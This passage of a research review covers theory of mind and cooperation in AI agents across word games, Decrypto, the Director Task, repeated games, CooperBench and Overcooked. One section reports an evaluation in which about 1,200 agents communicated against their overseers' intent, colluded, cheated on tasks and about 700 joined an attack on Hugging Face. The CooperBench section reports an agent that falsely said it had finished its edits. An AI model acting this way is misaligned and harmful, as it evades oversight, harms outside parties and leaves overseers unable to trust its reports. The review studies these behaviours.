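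If neither player knows the other's profession, neither can expect the other to think of tailoring or surgery, so the right word is "bicycle", which is unrelated to both.

No simple habit works in all three cases. Players who always look for a word that links the two professions succeed only when the knowledge is mutual, and players who always choose their own profession's word never match. But in the one-sided game, the surgeon can get the answer right just by thinking of his own job, so only the tailor has to take the other player's perspective.

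Rocca and colleagues ran 90 games with each of 14 models, combining ten pairs of professions, three states of knowledge and three prompts. The prompts asked for an immediate answer, step-by-step reasoning, or reasoning about what each player knew of the other. Each game was played by two copies of the same model. Twelve of the models were open, with between 1 and 31 billion parameters. The other two were Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is much larger, and a lightweight model from the same family. All the researchers work at Google, which makes both of these models.

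Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right word in nearly every game when knowledge was mutual or one-sided, whatever the prompt. Most of the other models agreed on the right word in less than half of the mutual games and about 20–30% of the one-sided ones. Two players choosing at random would both pick the right word about 6% of the time, so these models did better than chance, but not reliably. In most of the failures, the player in the tailor's position chose "fabric" or "stitches".

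Models did worst in games where neither player knew the other's profession. Most succeeded in 10–30% of these games with the prompt about each player's knowledge. Nearly all failed with the more general prompts, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble. At least one player usually chose the word for its own profession, which the other player had no reason to think of.

### Where the reasoning went wrong

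The models' written reasoning shows how they failed in the one-sided games. One model in the tailor's position wrote, "The surgeon knows I'm a tailor and I know they're a surgeon," although the prompt had said that the surgeon did not know the model was a tailor. The model treated its private knowledge as mutual and chose "fabric". Another model, in a game where neither player knew anything about the other, assumed that its partner was also a tailor.

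In the one-sided games that ended without a match, the most common errors were misstating what the partner knew or ignoring what the prompt said about it. The models rarely got their own knowledge wrong. When knowledge was mutual, some models made far-fetched associations or invented a rule that they should be original. In many failed games, a model described both players' knowledge correctly but still chose a word that didn't match, which is the same gap between describing knowledge and acting on it that appeared in the stories.

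Rocca and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to classify the errors and haven't yet measured how often people would agree with its classifications. Gemini also wrote the ten scenarios and was the best player. The success rates don't need a judge, since they depend only on whether two words match. But the word lists reflect Gemini's own associations between words and jobs, which may have helped it.

It matters more that the researchers decided in advance which word was right, although the players were told only to match. If both players always chose the alphabetically first word, they would win every game without considering what anyone knew, but the scoring would credit only a third of those wins. "Bicycle" is also open to dispute as the right word. A tailor who sees "scalpel" on the list could guess that her partner is a surgeon and choose "stitches". A surgeon who notices "fabric" could reason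 the same way, but their match would count as accidental.

The one-sided games are the best evidence here, because there is a strong reason to choose "scalpel" and the most common mistake contradicts the prompt. But each model played only ten of them with each prompt, and two of the ten scenarios pair a tailor with a surgeon. There was no human comparison, so nobody knows how often people would choose the words the researchers consider right.

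### Hints for one listener and not another

Playing with a copy of itself is also unusually easy for a model, because the copy has the same associations. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) tested models in a board game with different partners, including people.

In this version of Decrypto, Alice and Bob share four secret keywords in a fixed order, such as "star", "jazz", "thunder" and "plane". In each round, Alice draws a three-digit code, such as 2-3-4, and gives a public hint for each digit. "Bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff" would point Bob to jazz, thunder and plane. An eavesdropper, Eve, hears the hints but doesn't know the keywords. Bob and Eve each guess the code, and then everyone learns what it was, so Eve gradually finds out what kind of hint goes with each digit. Alice and Bob lose after two wrong guesses by Bob or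 two right ones by Eve, and win if they last eight rounds.

Alice has to think about two listeners with different knowledge. After models playing Alice had given their hints, Lupu and colleagues asked them to predict Eve's guess. Eve guessed the code correctly about 52% of the time, but every model tested except Llama 3.1 70B predicted that she would be right in nearly every round. They predicted this even for the first round, when Eve has no basis for a guess and 24 codes are possible. Stressing in the prompt that Eve didn't know the keywords made no difference.

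Lupu and colleagues call this a double failure. The models predicted Eve's guess as if she had the keywords, and if they really expected her to guess the code, they should have given different hints. The second failure is less certain than the first, because the models were asked for a prediction only after giving the hints, and may not have made one before then.

The same models could recognise Eve's ignorance when the question pointed to it. In another test, a model played Eve and guessed the four keywords wrongly. The researchers then revealed the keywords and asked what a second eavesdropper would have thought they were. Most models did well at avoiding the true keywords in their answers, but hardly any repeated their own wrong guess, although an eavesdropper with the same information might be expected to make it.

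To compare models with people, Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games between human partners, then replaced Bob with a model that had to interpret the human Alice's hints. The human teams won four of the ten games, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning won about 17% and GPT-4o about 3%. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because Alice's hints were recorded and she couldn't respond to the model's mistakes. In a live game, an Alice who saw Bob misunderstand "Zeus" could try a different kind of hint next time.

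A program can coordinate very well without representing what its partner knows, as long as the partner makes the same associations, as a copy does. This was true of two very simple programs that choose hints using GloVe and Word2Vec, older methods that learn from text alone which words occur in similar contexts. When both players used these programs, they beat every language model team in the study. As Bob with a human Alice, they lost all ten games. If the two programs choose hints with looser associations, even they no longer interpret each other's hints correctly. For "fire", GloVe's fiftieth-closest noun is "oil", which isn't among Word2Vec's closest thousand.

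### What the speaker can see

What a partner knows sometimes depends on where they are standing. Psychologists test this with the Director Task, where a participant and a "director" stand on opposite sides of a shelf. Some compartments have a solid back, so the participant sees objects that the director can't. If the director asks for the topmost star and the highest star is in one of these compartments, he must mean the highest one he can see. Boaz Keysar and colleagues reported in 2003 that adults also make mistakes on this task.

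Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, gave the task to four OpenAI models that can process images. The instructions said that the user couldn't see into compartments with a dark background. On requests that identified an object by its position from the director's side, o3 was right an estimated 97% of the time when no hidden object fitted the description, and 37% when one did. The smaller o4-mini fell from 66% to 17%, and GPT-4o from 45% to 13%.

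When Prunty and colleagues also described the shelves in text, the models did better overall but showed a similar pattern, so trouble interpreting the images isn't the main reason for their errors. The task doesn't need elaborate reasoning about minds either. The simple rule "ignore the dark compartments" would have been enough, and the models had the information to apply it.

Oddly, o3 did much better when the director's left was its own right, with its score falling only from 85% to 77%. A different test suggests how reasoning models may do this. It shows a person from above beside a symbol such as a 6, which looks like a 9 from the other side, and the model must say how the symbol looks to the person. Both o3 and o4-mini did best when the person faced the same way as the viewer or exactly the opposite way, and worse at angles in between. Prunty and colleagues think the models use a mirroring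 rule that swaps left and right, or 6 and 9, which works only when the person faces exactly the opposite way.

Newer models have replaced all four, so these figures may not describe current systems. They still show that a model can follow a partner's instructions very well when no objects are hidden, as o3 did, but do worse when the partner's view differs from its own.

### Making someone believe something

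An agent may also have to change what its partner believes. In the delivery example, the robot needs Mara to believe that the meeting place is the south gate, and it can send her a message. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf et al., 2026) tests whether models can get people to believe something without messages, only through what those people see happen.

The model controls a small simulated world, such as a hotel or a wedding reception. It can send characters in and out of rooms, move objects and change their condition. Its goal might be to make Liam believe Ava is in the break room while she is in the lobby. It can do this by bringing both of them into the break room, sending Liam out, and then moving Ava to the lobby. If the model moves Ava while Liam is still there, he sees her go and the plan fails. Harder tasks involve what one character believes about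 another's belief, or combine up to three goals that must all hold at the end.

There were 600 tasks, of which 440 involved a false belief. For each task, the researchers also wrote a finished story with the same outcome and asked the model about the beliefs in it. This allows a direct comparison between stating and acting. The percentages below follow from the counts that Slater and colleagues report for the false-belief tasks:

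| Model | Answered every question about the story | Produced the beliefs by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.3% | 0.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first at answering questions about a story but only fourth at acting. Acting is harder even apart from reasoning about other minds, because a plan has to satisfy every condition at once, while a model can answer questions one at a time. But GPT-5 faced the same difficulty and acted about as well as it answered.

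For GPT-5 the two abilities were also nearly independent. It completed 82% of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly, and 73% of those where it had got at least one wrong. A question about a story would therefore have been a poor test of what this model could do. This is the reverse of most of the evidence, which shows models stating more inferences than they can use.

Forty people did the tasks in a drag-and-drop version of the same world, after passing two simple tasks to show they understood it. They did better than every model except GPT-5, and their results varied less between settings than those of the models with useful scores. If changing a hotel into a military base changes a model's success rate, the model's ability probably still depends partly on familiar wording.

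The simulated people are easy partners because they go wherever the model sends them, never become suspicious and have no plans of their own. A model can also achieve some goals by following a standard recipe of showing the observer something, sending them away and then changing it. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) similarly warns that agents working together in a physical setting can coordinate better, or correctly predict what a partner is already doing, without attributing a mental state to the partner. For example, if a colleague is carrying a box towards a door, one can predict where she will go without thinking about her mind.

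Models do worse in harder settings. *ToMAS* (2026) cites work on simulated households in which leading models could report a partner's beliefs but scored 0% on difficult tasks that required using those beliefs. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, researchers widely expect memory, tools and other senses to improve agents' theory of mind during longer interactions, but the evidence so far is scarce and mixed.

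### Size, examples or practice

These experiments don't settle whether training on text alone is enough for a model to learn to act on what a partner knows. The language models tested are post-trained assistants, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's success in the word game may depend on its post-training. The small models failed, but a larger base model might succeed. The word game can't separate the effects of size and training, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best player, was the only model of its size and was also trained differently from the others.

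Rocca and colleagues nevertheless conclude that fine-tuning on theory-of-mind stories is unlikely to teach models to keep their own knowledge apart from a partner's. They recommend training on games in which success requires this, or using reinforcement learning on the reasoning itself. They didn't test this, but Decrypto offers a little support. Lupu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on a large set of theory-of-mind stories. Each played Bob with a human Alice. Both lost every game, and the fine-tuned version lost slightly sooner.

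Examples without a partner can repair some failures, though. Leonard and Murray (2026), in *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models*, asked LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open model that processes images, which side of a person in a picture an object was on. The model was always right when the person's viewpoint matched the camera's and always wrong when the two were opposed. After they fine-tuned it on worked examples with special tokens that encode the position and orientation of the person's body, its accuracy on the opposed views rose to at least 95%. A version trained with the same information in ordinary words reached 85%.

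Before this training, parts of LLaVA's network already responded to the direction the person was facing. The model had some of the information it needed but didn't use it, much like the models that correctly inferred that Mary was unaware of the mould. The fine-tuning was entirely non-interactive, but its data was designed to teach the missing step, which ordinary text and pictures rarely spell out. The model also learned only to describe a person's viewpoint, not to help that person.

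Saxena and colleagues compared two kinds of training more directly. Just before each test question, they briefly trained a model either to predict the text of related stories or to choose the right answers to questions about them. Here too, the feedback on answers didn't come from a partner. On a test of beliefs about beliefs, training on the answers beat training on the stories by 13.0 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 15.7 for GPT-oss-20B, and the stories alone brought no improvement. Training on the answers made no difference for the third model, Qwen 2.5 7B. A few training steps on a handful of stories are weak evidence about pretraining on trillions of words, but the results suggest that feedback on answers can help where more stories don't.

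GPT-5's performance is the best hint that practice at taking actions matters. Slater and colleagues suggest that it may do well when it has to act because developers increasingly train models as agents. Their data can't confirm this, because nobody outside OpenAI can run the same tasks on a version of GPT-5 without that training.

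## Whether models keep to a common goal

Cheating a partner takes as much perspective-taking as cooperating with one, so a good score on a perspective-taking test doesn't show whether an agent would cooperate.

In "Shared Cooperative Activity" (1992), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people doing something together must also respond to each other's intentions and actions, be committed to the joint activity, and be committed to supporting each other's efforts. The delivery robot meets the first condition if it changes its plan when Mara writes that she is lost. It meets the second if it keeps trying to hand over the parcel even when leaving it on the ground would finish the job sooner. It meets the third if it sends her directions, since finding the gate is her part of the job.

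Partners' plans can differ, but they have to fit together. Bratman imagines two people painting a house. If one insists on red and the other on blue, they aren't cooperating, even if the house ends up painted. Their plans do fit together if one wants cheap paint and the other wants paint from a particular shop, because they can buy cheap paint at that shop.

These conditions concern intentions, and behaviour is only indirect evidence of intentions. John Searle compared picnickers who run for cover when it starts to rain with dancers who do so as part of a routine. Each picnicker runs for their own sake, while the dancers run together, but an observer might see the same movements. A language model could likewise just be imitating the loyal colleagues in its training text. Bratman's conditions can therefore be used to assess a model's behaviour, but behaviour that fits them doesn't prove that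 the model has a shared goal. The strongest evidence comes from cases where helping the partner leaves the model worse off, or where no simple rule would produce the same behaviour.

### Ten rounds with the same partner

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had GPT-4 and four other models, all since superseded, play games against each other and against simple programs. Two players each choose one of two options at the same time, ten times in a row. The prompt lists the points for every combination and the results of earlier rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the points per round are:

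| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 8 each | player 0, partner 10 |
| Player defects | player 10, partner 0 | 5 each |

Defecting earns a player more in any one round, whatever the partner does, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

GPT-4 started by cooperating and continued for as long as its partner did. One of the programs defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 responded by defecting in all nine remaining rounds, and finished with 90 points to the program's 10. If GPT-4 had kept cooperating, it would have scored 18 points fewer (72) and the program 72 more (82).

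Akata and colleagues call this play unforgiving and selfish. "Unforgiving" fits better, because GPT-4 also cooperated in all ten rounds with a program that always cooperated, even in the last round, when the partner could no longer retaliate. It earned 80 points and could have earned 100 by defecting throughout. This looks more like a rule of cooperating until the partner defects, and never afterwards, than like a concern for its own score or the joint one. But telling GPT-4 more about its partner changed how it played. When the researchers told it in advance that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round. When they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it started cooperating again after a defection.

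The second game is the Battle of the Sexes. A couple wants to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If they choose the same event, the one who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they choose different events, neither gets any points. People who play this repeatedly often end up taking turns, so Akata and colleagues wrote a program that alternates between the two events, starting with the one that earns GPT-4 10 points.

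GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so the two players met in only five of the ten rounds and GPT-4 earned 5 × 10 = 50 points. If it had taken turns from the start, it would have earned 5 × 10 + 5 × 7 = 85.

GPT-4 could see the pattern. When the researchers asked it to predict the program's next move, it did so correctly from the fifth round on, and from the third round when it was only watching the game. They then had it predict the partner's move before making its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought. With this prompt, it began taking turns in the fifth round. The totals below follow from the moves that Akata and colleagues report, except that the last row is hypothetical:

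| GPT-4's play | GPT-4's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|
| Always its own favourite | 50 | 35 |
| Predicting the partner first | 71 | 65 |
| Taking turns from the start | 85 | 85 |

The same prompt helped when GPT-4 played with people. In an experiment with 195 participants, those whose GPT-4 partner predicted their move before choosing its own coordinated more often and scored higher in the Battle of the Sexes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two players cooperated slightly more often, but the participants' scores didn't change significantly.

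GPT-4 didn't meet Bratman's first condition when it played with the alternating program, because it didn't respond to what its partner was doing. It did take turns when given the new prompt, but this isn't evidence of a shared goal, because a player who cared only about its own points would do the same with this partner.

### Goals, prompts or post-training

Superficial changes to the prompt made little difference. GPT-4 still didn't take turns when Akata and colleagues renamed the options, changed points to dollars, or described the game as a collaborative project. Changing what they told it about the partner, or what they asked it to predict, had a much larger effect.

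The announced number of rounds also affects how to read the Prisoner's Dilemma result. In the last round, a self-interested player defects because there is no future cooperation to protect. If both players can foresee this, they also gain nothing by cooperating in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument requires a known last round. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that could talk to each other and didn't know when the game would end cooperated about 89–95% of the time through round 15. Such cooperation can be self-interested, since each player may want to keep the other cooperating.

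A game without any conflict of interest gives clearer evidence. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) includes a "harmony game", in which cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does, and also best for both together. A player pursuing either its own payoff or the joint payoff would therefore always cooperate. Models that don't reason before answering cooperated only about 60% of the time on average, so they apparently pursued neither goal consistently.

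Some of the cooperation may be imitation of people. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models reproduce the overall patterns of human choices in such games. A model could do this by predicting what people usually choose, without aiming for any particular result.

Post-training probably matters too. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Li and Shirado found that reasoning models cooperate less and enforce norms less than other models, and that groups with more of them earn less in repeated games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports differences between developers and generations of models. But these models also differ in size and training text, so post-training may not be the only cause.

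Reasoning can help or hurt coordination, depending on what the model reasons about. Predicting the partner's move helped GPT-4 coordinate. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), open models usually coordinated well when they answered immediately, but when they reasoned first, one player began sticking to its own preferred option and coordination got worse.

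Cooperation between copies of one model needs particular care. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) shows why a selfish player might cooperate with a partner who resembles it. Let $b$, between 0 and 1, be the weight that a player gives to the possibility that its partner will make the same choice as it does. If the partner's usual choice is $x$, the value of choosing $y$ is

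$$\Phi_x(y) = (1-b)\,u(y,x) + b\,u(y,y)$$

where $u$ gives the player's own points. Take one round with the payoffs above and a partner who usually cooperates. Cooperating is worth 8, and defecting is worth $10(1-b) + 5b = 10 - 5b$. Cooperation pays as soon as $b$ exceeds 0.4, even if the player cares nothing for its partner. The basic prompt in Akata and colleagues' study mentioned only "another player", so GPT-4 had no obvious reason to calculate like this. Its rule of cooperating until the partner defects is enough to explain the result.

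### Two programmers on the same code

In these games, a player can only pick one of two options. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of agents on tasks closer to ordinary teamwork. In each of its 652 tasks, the two agents each add a different new feature to the same open-source software. They work on separate copies of the code and can message each other at any time, but neither can see the other's assignment or changes. A program then merges their work and runs the tests for both features, and the pair succeeds only if all the tests pass. The two features are compatible, but adding them often means changing the same lines.

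For comparison, the researchers also gave both features to a single agent. The percentages below follow from the numbers of solved tasks that they report:

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 21.6% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 6.3% | 4.6% |

Larger teams did even worse. On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Even without coordination problems, success would drop somewhat if each extra agent added another feature that could fail. But if that were the only cause, and every feature were equally likely to fail, success would fall only to about 57% with three agents and 47% with four.

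The comparison favours the single agent because it sees both assignments and all the code. Khatua and colleagues didn't test human pairs under these conditions, so it isn't clear how much worse people would do in pairs than alone.

The agents didn't succeed more often when they could send messages, although some used as much as a fifth of their steps to do so. Messages did help them avoid editing the same lines. When the researchers merged the code with the standard tool alone, GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without. After further automatic steps resolved the remaining conflicts, both figures were 27.9%, so software could provide the same benefit that GPT-5 got from messages.

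In one task, two agents each had to add an option to the same function. In ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit, they agreed on where to work but didn't check that they understood the options the same way. One option should have been off by default, but the second agent reported it as on, and the first didn't object.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts and sorted them by cause. In 42%, the failure was one of functional use: one agent had clearly said what it was doing, and the other didn't take that work into account. In another 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. The remaining 26% were failures of communication, such as not answering a partner's question about which approach to take.

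The broken promises look most like a lack of commitment. One agent promised to add two parameters to a function and reported that it had, but the merged code contained only one and the tests failed. Unlike a player who defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, this agent gained nothing by letting its partner down, because the failure counted against both. It was unreliable, but nothing in the example suggests that it preferred another goal.

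The instructions may also have contributed. They told each agent to build its own feature and prevent merge conflicts, and said that the researchers would test the merged code. They didn't explicitly say that neither agent would succeed unless both features worked. Agents that focused on dividing up the lines of code were doing much of what the prompt stressed.

Some pairs did better. They agreed explicitly on who would do what, reserved particular lines for each agent, or offered each other complete plans to choose between. Khatua and colleagues didn't ask for these strategies and saw them only rarely. They still conclude from them that the agents can already coordinate but do so unreliably.

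### Knowing what to tell whom

YS, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *SOTOPIA-TOM* whether agents can share what a group needs and keep the rest to themselves. They used a language model to help write 160 workplace scenarios for groups of three to five agents. In one, a manager, a personnel officer and a finance officer are planning layoffs. The manager needs to know the earliest lawful date, but the personnel officer mustn't reveal that a particular employee is on protected leave.

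Agents can write to the whole group or privately to chosen members. Their instructions list what they may share, what they must keep secret, and which role is likely to know about each subject. Each agent has to work out what to ask.

A language model judged whether agents gave permitted facts to the right people, whether they asked the right person for what they lacked, how quickly they got it, and whether they leaked secrets. Two of the researchers checked a sample of its decisions and found 94.7% of them correct. The overall score is the geometric mean of the four measures, so one weak measure lowers it a lot. A group with 0.9 on three measures and 0.2 on the fourth would score 0.62.

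GPT-5 had the best overall score of the six models, at 0.62. All six were poor at seeking out information they lacked, which is a serious weakness in a partner because an agent that never asks depends on others to guess what it needs.

Prompting agents to track each other's beliefs gave the best overall score for five of the six models. For GPT-4o, it raised the score from 0.15 to 0.40 and cut the rate of serious leaks from 9.9% to 2.7%. Similarly, GPT-4 coordinated better after predicting its partner's move, and models in *SimpleToM* predicted behaviour better after being reminded what the person knew. Models may therefore sometimes seem poorly committed to a partner because they don't use perspective-taking at the right moment.

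The scenarios can't show whether a model would protect someone's interests without instructions. An agent that keeps the employee's leave secret is following a written rule, and might have told everyone if there had been no rule.

### A common effort that nobody assigned

A far larger group of agents has worked together outside experiments on teamwork. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. One agent coordinated much of the work by assigning tasks to others, which often delegated parts of those tasks. Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the group.

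Judged by behaviour alone, these agents came closer to meeting Bratman's conditions than most pairs in *CooperBench* did, since some supported the others at risk to themselves. They may have had little to lose, however, because some of them believed they had already seen information that would disqualify them. Many agents also had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, so a general way of cheating would have helped each of them with its own task.

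Their success is weak evidence of what a model can learn from text alone. In a separate summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) cites OpenAI's account that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, so they had practised acting where other agents could answer. He also reports that a single internal model was behind most of the activity. Many of the agents were therefore working with copies of themselves, which are unusually easy to cooperate with.

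## Artificial agents trained with and without partners

Nobody outside OpenAI can retrain those agents without the message boards to see what difference the practice made, but researchers can run this kind of comparison with small agents in simple games. They choose whether an agent learns from recordings, from playing with copies of itself, or from playing with many different partners. These small agents know no language, so the results don't apply directly to language models.

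### Acting on what another agent can see

Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020) based the task in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* on experiments with chimpanzees. When a low-ranking and a high-ranking chimpanzee can both reach food, the high-ranking one almost always gets it. But if the high-ranking one can't see one of the pieces, the low-ranking one takes advantage of this and gets more food.

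In the computer version, a learning agent shares a grid with a dominant agent and one piece of food. The dominant agent sees only what is in front of it. The learner gains 1,000 points for eating food that the dominant agent can't see and loses 1,000 for eating food that it can see. The learner also loses 0.1 points for each step. It isn't told what the dominant agent sees, so it has to work this out from where that agent is, which way it faces and where the food is. The points are its only feedback over 20 million steps.

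The best version ate the food in about 93% of the cases where it should have, and left it alone in 99% of the cases where it should have. On the sensitivity measure for the false-belief stories, that is close to the maximum of 1:

$$S = P(\text{eats} \mid \text{unseen}) - P(\text{eats} \mid \text{seen}) = 0.934 - 0.007 = 0.927$$

Labash and colleagues also used labelled examples to train a similar network only to judge whether the dominant agent could see the food. The network was more than 90% accurate after four passes through the data when given the scene as a fixed map, but reached only about 83% after twenty passes when given the scene from the learner's own viewpoint.

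The result was reversed when the agent had to act. The only agents that learned the task well saw the scene from their own viewpoint and chose moves relative to the way they faced, such as "forward" or "left". The map made it easier to judge what the other agent saw but harder to turn that judgement into steps towards the food. Labash and colleagues tried four combinations of views and moves, and only one performed well. Yet in three of them, a simple classifier could reliably tell from the trained network whether the dominant agent saw the food, so even an agent this small can represent what another sees without making good use of it.

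The dominant agent never moves or reacts, and the penalty comes from the rules of the game. The learner therefore practised acting, but without a partner, and could have learned much the same thing by avoiding a lamp's beam. Labash and colleagues call the result "level 0" perspective-taking because their agent needed thousands of practice rounds on this one task, whereas children and chimpanzees pass such tests without training. The task also rewards taking food out of the other agent's sight, so it doesn't test cooperation.

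An earlier system, ToMnet, learned without acting. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how Rabinowitz and colleagues trained it to predict the movements of simulated agents from examples of their behaviour. In its version of the false-belief task, an agent that prefers blue objects has to make a detour while the blue object swaps places with another. ToMnet has to predict whether the agent will head for the old place or the new one. Labash and colleagues report that it passed some relevant tests, so observing agents can be enough to learn to predict their behaviour.

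However, Mao and colleagues cite Jara-Ettinger's objection that ToMnet, which learned by watching, needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old infant. An infant would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day to see that many by six months. The agent that learned by acting took 20 million steps, so it wasn't obviously more efficient, although steps and samples are different units.

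### Recordings against practice in a kitchen

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) directly compared training on recordings with training through practice. The agents played a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. Between them, the cooks have to put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. The five kitchens cause different problems. In one, a ring-shaped corridor, the cooks block each other unless they go round in the same direction.

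The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and used half of the recordings to train an agent by behavioural cloning. This clone learned only from the recordings. Other agents learned by self-play or in a population of three that practised together. Another agent practised with the clone as its partner. For a quick first test, the researchers trained a second clone on the other half of the recordings and used it as a stand-in for a person.

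The self-play and population agents did extremely well when paired with agents like themselves. When paired with the human stand-in, they struggled to do even as well as the clone, which had learned from records alone. The agent that had practised with the clone, and so drew on both records and practice, did best with the stand-in.

The test favoured the clone, because the stand-in was also a clone made from the same kind of recordings. Clones sometimes got stuck, for example by walking into each other repeatedly, as one would expect of learners that never had to continue from their own mistakes. Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made a clone take a random action after three steps in the same place.

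Next, 60 people each played with one of three agents in all five kitchens. Those who played with the agent that had practised with the clone scored significantly higher than those with a self-play or population agent. The clone-trained agent was better in three kitchens and about level with the best alternative in the other two. In some cases, people paired with it outscored pairs of people. The researchers had left out 41 games, many because the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. When they included these games, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

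The clone never played with people, so the study doesn't show how well an agent that learned only from records would cooperate with people. Carroll and colleagues expect the clone to do worse than the agent that practised with it, at least where that agent beat human pairs, because an imitator usually can't outperform the people it imitates.

A shared reward didn't guarantee that an agent would do its part. In most kitchens, agents that started training with a competent clone tended not to learn to cook properly, and let the clone earn the points for both. They would have earned more by helping, but they already got a fairly high reward for standing by. Carroll and colleagues avoided this by starting the training with self-play and gradually switching to the clone.

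### How self-play creates private conventions

Self-play has produced very strong players of competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's mistake can only help the agent. Carroll and colleagues use two small games to show how cooperation differs. In the competitive game, the agent assumes its opponent will make the best possible reply and expects 3 points, but it gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent expects its partner to help it earn 8 points, but it gets only 1 if the partner does something else.

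A reduced version of the ring-shaped kitchen shows where the false expectations come from. Suppose two cooks each go clockwise or anticlockwise and earn 1 point if they choose the same direction, and nothing if they don't. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent goes clockwise. In self-play its partner is a copy, so the partner also goes clockwise with probability $p$. Going clockwise therefore earns $p$ on average and going anticlockwise earns $1-p$. The advantage of going clockwise is

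$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

If $p$ starts at 0.51, clockwise is slightly better and training raises $p$. This increases clockwise's advantage, so $p$ keeps rising until the agent always goes clockwise. If $p$ starts at 0.49, the agent ends up always going anticlockwise. Either way, it then scores 1 in every round with its copy. But two agents trained separately are equally likely to settle on the same direction or on opposite ones, so they score one half on average.

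More self-play doesn't fix this, because an agent's copy always behaves as expected. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) points out that once two cooperating agents have found a solution, neither gains anything by trying another on its own. But in a competitive game, each player keeps earning rewards for finding new weaknesses in the other, so both keep meeting new situations.

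Carroll and colleagues observed such conventions. In the ring, self-play agents usually relied on everyone going in one direction for a given part of the task. They collided with people and kept pushing until the person gave way. In another kitchen, the agents used only one of the two pots, and waited beside it while their partner filled the other. Conventions can also be signals. Agents trained together on the card game Hanabi learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which a person would not guess.

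People can learn an agent's habits during a game and work around them, but the stand-in couldn't. Carroll and colleagues think this may be why the self-play agents fared less badly with real people than with the stand-in. A human-AI team can therefore get a decent score even if the person did all the adapting.

### Practising with many partners

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tried to solve the problem without recordings of people. They first trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that chance would lead them to different conventions. They saved each agent before training, when it earned half its final reward, and at the end of training, which gave them partners of different skill. A new agent then practised with all these partners. Because the partners no longer learned, the new agent had to adapt to them. They call this method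 Fictitious Co-Play.

The unskilled partners turned out to be essential. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game by agents that practised with all the saved versions and by agents that practised only with fully trained partners:

| Partner in the test | Practised with all versions | Practised with fully trained partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 |
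| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

An agent trained only with experts has never encountered a partner who stands still or wanders off, as people often do. The number of training partners mattered less. When paired with the human clone, the agent delivered 8.4 soups after training with versions of four agents, 10.6 with versions of 32, and 10.8 with versions of 128.

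In a study with 114 people, teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with an agent trained by self-play, one from a population trained together, or one trained with a model that imitates people. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent as a partner. Both the people and this agent used the two pots about equally, while the other agents used one pot much more than the other.

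Training with the varied population beat training with a single human clone, but that clone had learned from only half of five recorded games per kitchen, whereas each of the 32 artificial partners trained for a billion steps. The result therefore doesn't show that human recordings are of little use. Strouse and colleagues mention that other researchers made agents more robust by training them with several human clones, and suggest combining human-like partners with varied ones.

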